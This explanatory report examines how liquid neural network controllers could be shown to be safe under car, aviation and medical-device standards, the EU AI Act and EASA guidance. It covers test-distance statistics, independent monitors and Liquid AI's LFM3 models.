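Driving n kilometres without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that a car's failure rate is below about 3/n per kilometre. For the 1 km Lexus test, that limit would be three failures per kilometre, or one every 333 metres. The limit applies only if there were no failures, and completing the route does not establish this, because a network could complete it after the safety driver had intervened.

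| Highest acceptable rate | Distance without failure | Driving time at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| One lane departure in 100 km | 300 km | 10 hours |
| One lane departure in 10,000 km | 30,000 km | 1,000 hours |
| One death in 100 million km | 300 million km | 1,140 years |

The last row is a realistic target for a car meant to be about as safe as a human driver, since American roads have recently had roughly one death for every 130 million kilometres driven. A single death during the test would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the test would have to be extended to about 470 million kilometres.

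The formula also assumes that test conditions resemble those in use. Driving the same kilometre 30,000 times adds up to 30,000 km, but it tests the network on much the same road each time. If the developers retrain the network, they have a different controller, so they can't simply add the old distance to the new one.

A research group with a few cars could easily run a 30,000 km test, which would be a large improvement on the evidence so far. But no company can show by test driving alone that a new network is as safe as a human driver before selling it, which is why there are standards for how companies design, analyse and monitor these systems.

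### Cars: faults and insufficiencies

Carmakers use three related documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. Carmakers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often cars are in situations where it could do so, and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be.

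A steering network can also cause an accident when every part works as designed. For example, it may fail to detect the edge of a snow-covered road even though the software has no programming error and the camera isn't broken. ISO 21448 covers such functional insufficiencies in systems that have to perceive their surroundings.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. It covers production cars and is not limited to particular AI methods, so it applies to a CfC as it does to any other method. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would make every use of AI acceptably safe, because the uses differ too much and the technology changes too fast. The document instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

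That argument has to cover much more than the trained network. ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on the data, the software used for training, virtual and physical tests, and measures during operation. Developers also have to re-evaluate the argument periodically and plan for retraining and new approval. They take the list of hazards from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover.

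The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard. Since 10 February 2026, ISO has listed it as published but due for revision. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

### Aircraft: assurance of the learning process

Aviation has stricter targets, usually less than one such failure per billion flight hours for failures that could destroy a large aircraft. By the same arithmetic, a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Regulators therefore rely heavily on development assurance, which means checking how a company turned requirements into a design and the design into code.

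A trained network doesn't fit this process, because no engineer writes the rule that connects a picture to a command. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an extension called learning assurance, which its March 2024 concept paper defines as planned and systematic work to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. The trained system has to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and be sufficiently robust and able to generalise to new data.

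Aircraft equipment has an assurance level from A to E, with A for failures that could destroy the aircraft and B for the next most serious. In the 2024 paper, EASA initially accepts supervised learning only below levels A and B, because suitable ways of meeting the hardest objectives don't exist yet. A CfC trained by imitation learning, which is a form of supervised learning, could therefore perform a minor function but not fly an airliner.

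The amount of authority the network has also matters. In EASA's scheme, an assistant that only advises a pilot is at Level 1. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved. A drone that finds its own way to a chair would be at Level 2 or Level 3, depending on the pilot's role.

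The 2024 paper only goes up to Level 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that explores Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. That addition matters for LNN-Fly, which learned to avoid obstacles this way. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

Binding rules are still at an early stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments it had received by March. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. When the consultation opened, Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that this second proposal was planned for 2026.

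The matching industry standard is also late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019, which is writing a standard for equipment with machine learning, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and a committee meeting on 7 December. Supporting information, worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

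A trained CfC with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same state and inputs, so it does not fit EUROCAE's description of AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

Some projects can go ahead without final rules. According to the second version of its AI roadmap, EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects in 2023 through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover. The applications closest to use seem to be assistants rather than controllers. Ryan describes ten finalists, chosen from 50 submissions, at an EASA event in September 2026. They include one program that helps crews compare options, one that analyses safety reports and one that assists certification engineers.

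### Medical devices and the EU's AI Act

A CfC that predicts deaths in intensive care would face different regulators. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of AI devices describe the model, its data and its intended users in their submissions. It also recommends that they report how well the model performs for relevant groups of patients and plan how to monitor it after release. The AUC of 0.84 on one set of hospital records would be a small part of such a submission.

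Retraining raises the same problem here as in a car, since the regulator hasn't reviewed the retrained network. Under FDA guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a change control plan with the original application. The plan lists the intended updates and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application.

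In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the developers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery as examples of such systems. Developers must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

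Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products under certain safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards before they had to comply.

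Neither date applies directly to a network that steers a car or an aircraft, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws and affects them through future rules made under those laws. For aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) quotes the wording that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" in rules on AI safety components. EASA's proposal of November 2025 responds to the same part of the Act.

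### Whether causality, size and explanation count

These documents address explainability more clearly than any other property that the developers of liquid networks advertise. EASA calls it "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". An explanation must be understandable, reliable and relevant, and must come at the right time for the person who needs it. A plot of 19 neurons that a crash investigator can study for weeks may not help a pilot who has only seconds to read it.

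The saliency maps in the driving experiments are hard to call "reliable", because they leave out the controller and no one seems to have checked whether they are faithful. EASA also accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "black box", in which case they have to reduce the remaining risk by other means. Explanation therefore supports the evidence on performance and robustness but doesn't replace it. Similarly, the AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, and separately requires accuracy and robustness.

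EASA's paper lists helping engineers find causal relationships between a model's inputs and its outputs as one reason for explainability. An engineer could find these relationships by changing one feature of the scene at a time. The LTC's resemblance to a dynamic causal model would not help the engineer find them.

ISO/PAS 8800 uses "causal model" in yet another sense, to mean a description of how a cause, such as a gap in the training data, leads to a wrong output and then to a dangerous movement of the car. An engineer can write such a description for any kind of network.

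A network's small size does not by itself count as assurance under EASA's definition of learning assurance or ISO's account of what an assurance argument needs. It may make the required evidence easier to produce, but a developer could not present the 19 neurons alone, because EASA assesses a bounded unit that contains the machine learning models and the processing before and after them. In a camera-based controller, that unit includes the much larger convolutional head.

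EASA's September 2026 paper to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific lists questions to put to applicants: what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal and rare conditions, how the operator will detect declining performance, and whether the human's role is realistic (EASA, 2026). A developer would have to answer the same questions about an LSTM.

### A small network under supervision

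The case for using a liquid network in a safety-critical machine is strongest when the network has a limited task and a separate system checks its commands. *Trustworthy Machine Learning for Controlled Dynamic Systems* (2023), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, shows why the check is needed. It describes ship controllers that learned by trial and error to follow a path and avoid collisions. An operator could set how cautious they were, but rare collisions still happened. For the ferry milliAmpere, the thesis adds a safety filter that works with any controller.

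Supervision also makes the test distance more manageable. Suppose a network would leave its lane once in 10,000 km, and an independent monitor fails to catch one such error in 10,000. The two together would fail once in 100 million kilometres:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Testing over 300 million km is not feasible, but the developer could test the network over 30,000 km and the monitor on 30,000 planted errors. The network would have to finish without a failure, and the monitor would have to catch every error. Each result would then hold at 95% confidence, so both would hold together at 90% or more.

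The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. If both use the same camera, low sun may cause both to fail at once. If that happens once in a million kilometres, the combined system will fail at least that often, however good the two parts are otherwise. The case for multiplying would be much more convincing if the monitor had its own sensor, such as radar.

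Adding a monitor may not relax the requirements on the network. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component protects against its failures. In the 2024 paper, EASA rules out such reductions for items inside a machine learning unit until there is more experience. An aircraft maker therefore could not use a filter to lower a CfC from level A to level C.

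A compact controller would help most if it received the car's position and heading instead of images, because current reachability programs may be able to handle such a system. Small size also helps with the thesis's method, which divides a network into regions where it behaves like a linear formula. The thesis finds that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers and inputs. The method requires piecewise linear networks, so it would not work on a standard CfC, which has a sigmoid gate.

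If a car's position and heading are already known, an engineer can steer it with a formula containing two constants, and the stability of that formula is much easier to prove than that of a CfC. A CfC would have to drive noticeably better to justify the extra work. It might do so where measurements arrive irregularly, as in the slowed-down LNN-Fly tests, or where nobody has a good physical model of the machine.

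The roles could also be reversed, with a small liquid network monitoring a larger system and raising an alarm when their commands differ. Its low computing needs would be useful in that role. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function, so the monitor would need an assurance argument too. The developer would have to show how many errors it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

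### Research vehicles and commercial products

The published LTC, NCP and CfC experiments used research cars and drones, and the papers do not report that any of the networks were certified. Companies seldom disclose which networks their products contain, so a liquid controller could be in commercial use without a public record. A certified liquid controller would be strong evidence for the 2022 claim, because outside assessors would have examined its whole safety case.

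Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Rus founded the company Liquid AI in 2023. Its current products work differently from liquid networks, although its name and its "Liquid Foundation Models" recall them. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3*, published on 27 October 2026, presents six models for text, images, sound and decisions, all built on the same base. The text model has 1.7 billion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the complete CfC driving system. Liquid AI's suggested uses include sorting email, managing a calendar and searching the web.

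The text model has 24 layers:

| Type of layer | Number | What it combines at each position in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gated short convolution | 13 | The current word fragment and a few neighbours, seven in all |
| Sliding-window attention | 5 | Up to 256 recent fragments |
| Global attention | 6 | All the text so far |

None of these layers solves a differential equation or uses the time between inputs. The convolutions use gates to scale signals, as the CfC does, but so does the LSTM. A CfC's memory has a fixed size, while the memory of global attention grows with the text because it keeps information about every earlier fragment.

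The tests in the Prius, the Lexus and the drones are therefore not evidence about LFM3, and LFM3's performance on office tasks does not show that a CfC can steer. Liquid AI emphasises that its models are small enough to run on phones and laptops, where the text model needs about one gigabyte of memory. The announcement includes supporting statements from AMD, Ambarella and Qualcomm, which all make chips for such devices, and presents LFM3 as a base model that customers can train further on their own data for specialised applications. A customer who wanted to use one of these models to control a vehicle would have to build the assurance case from the beginning.
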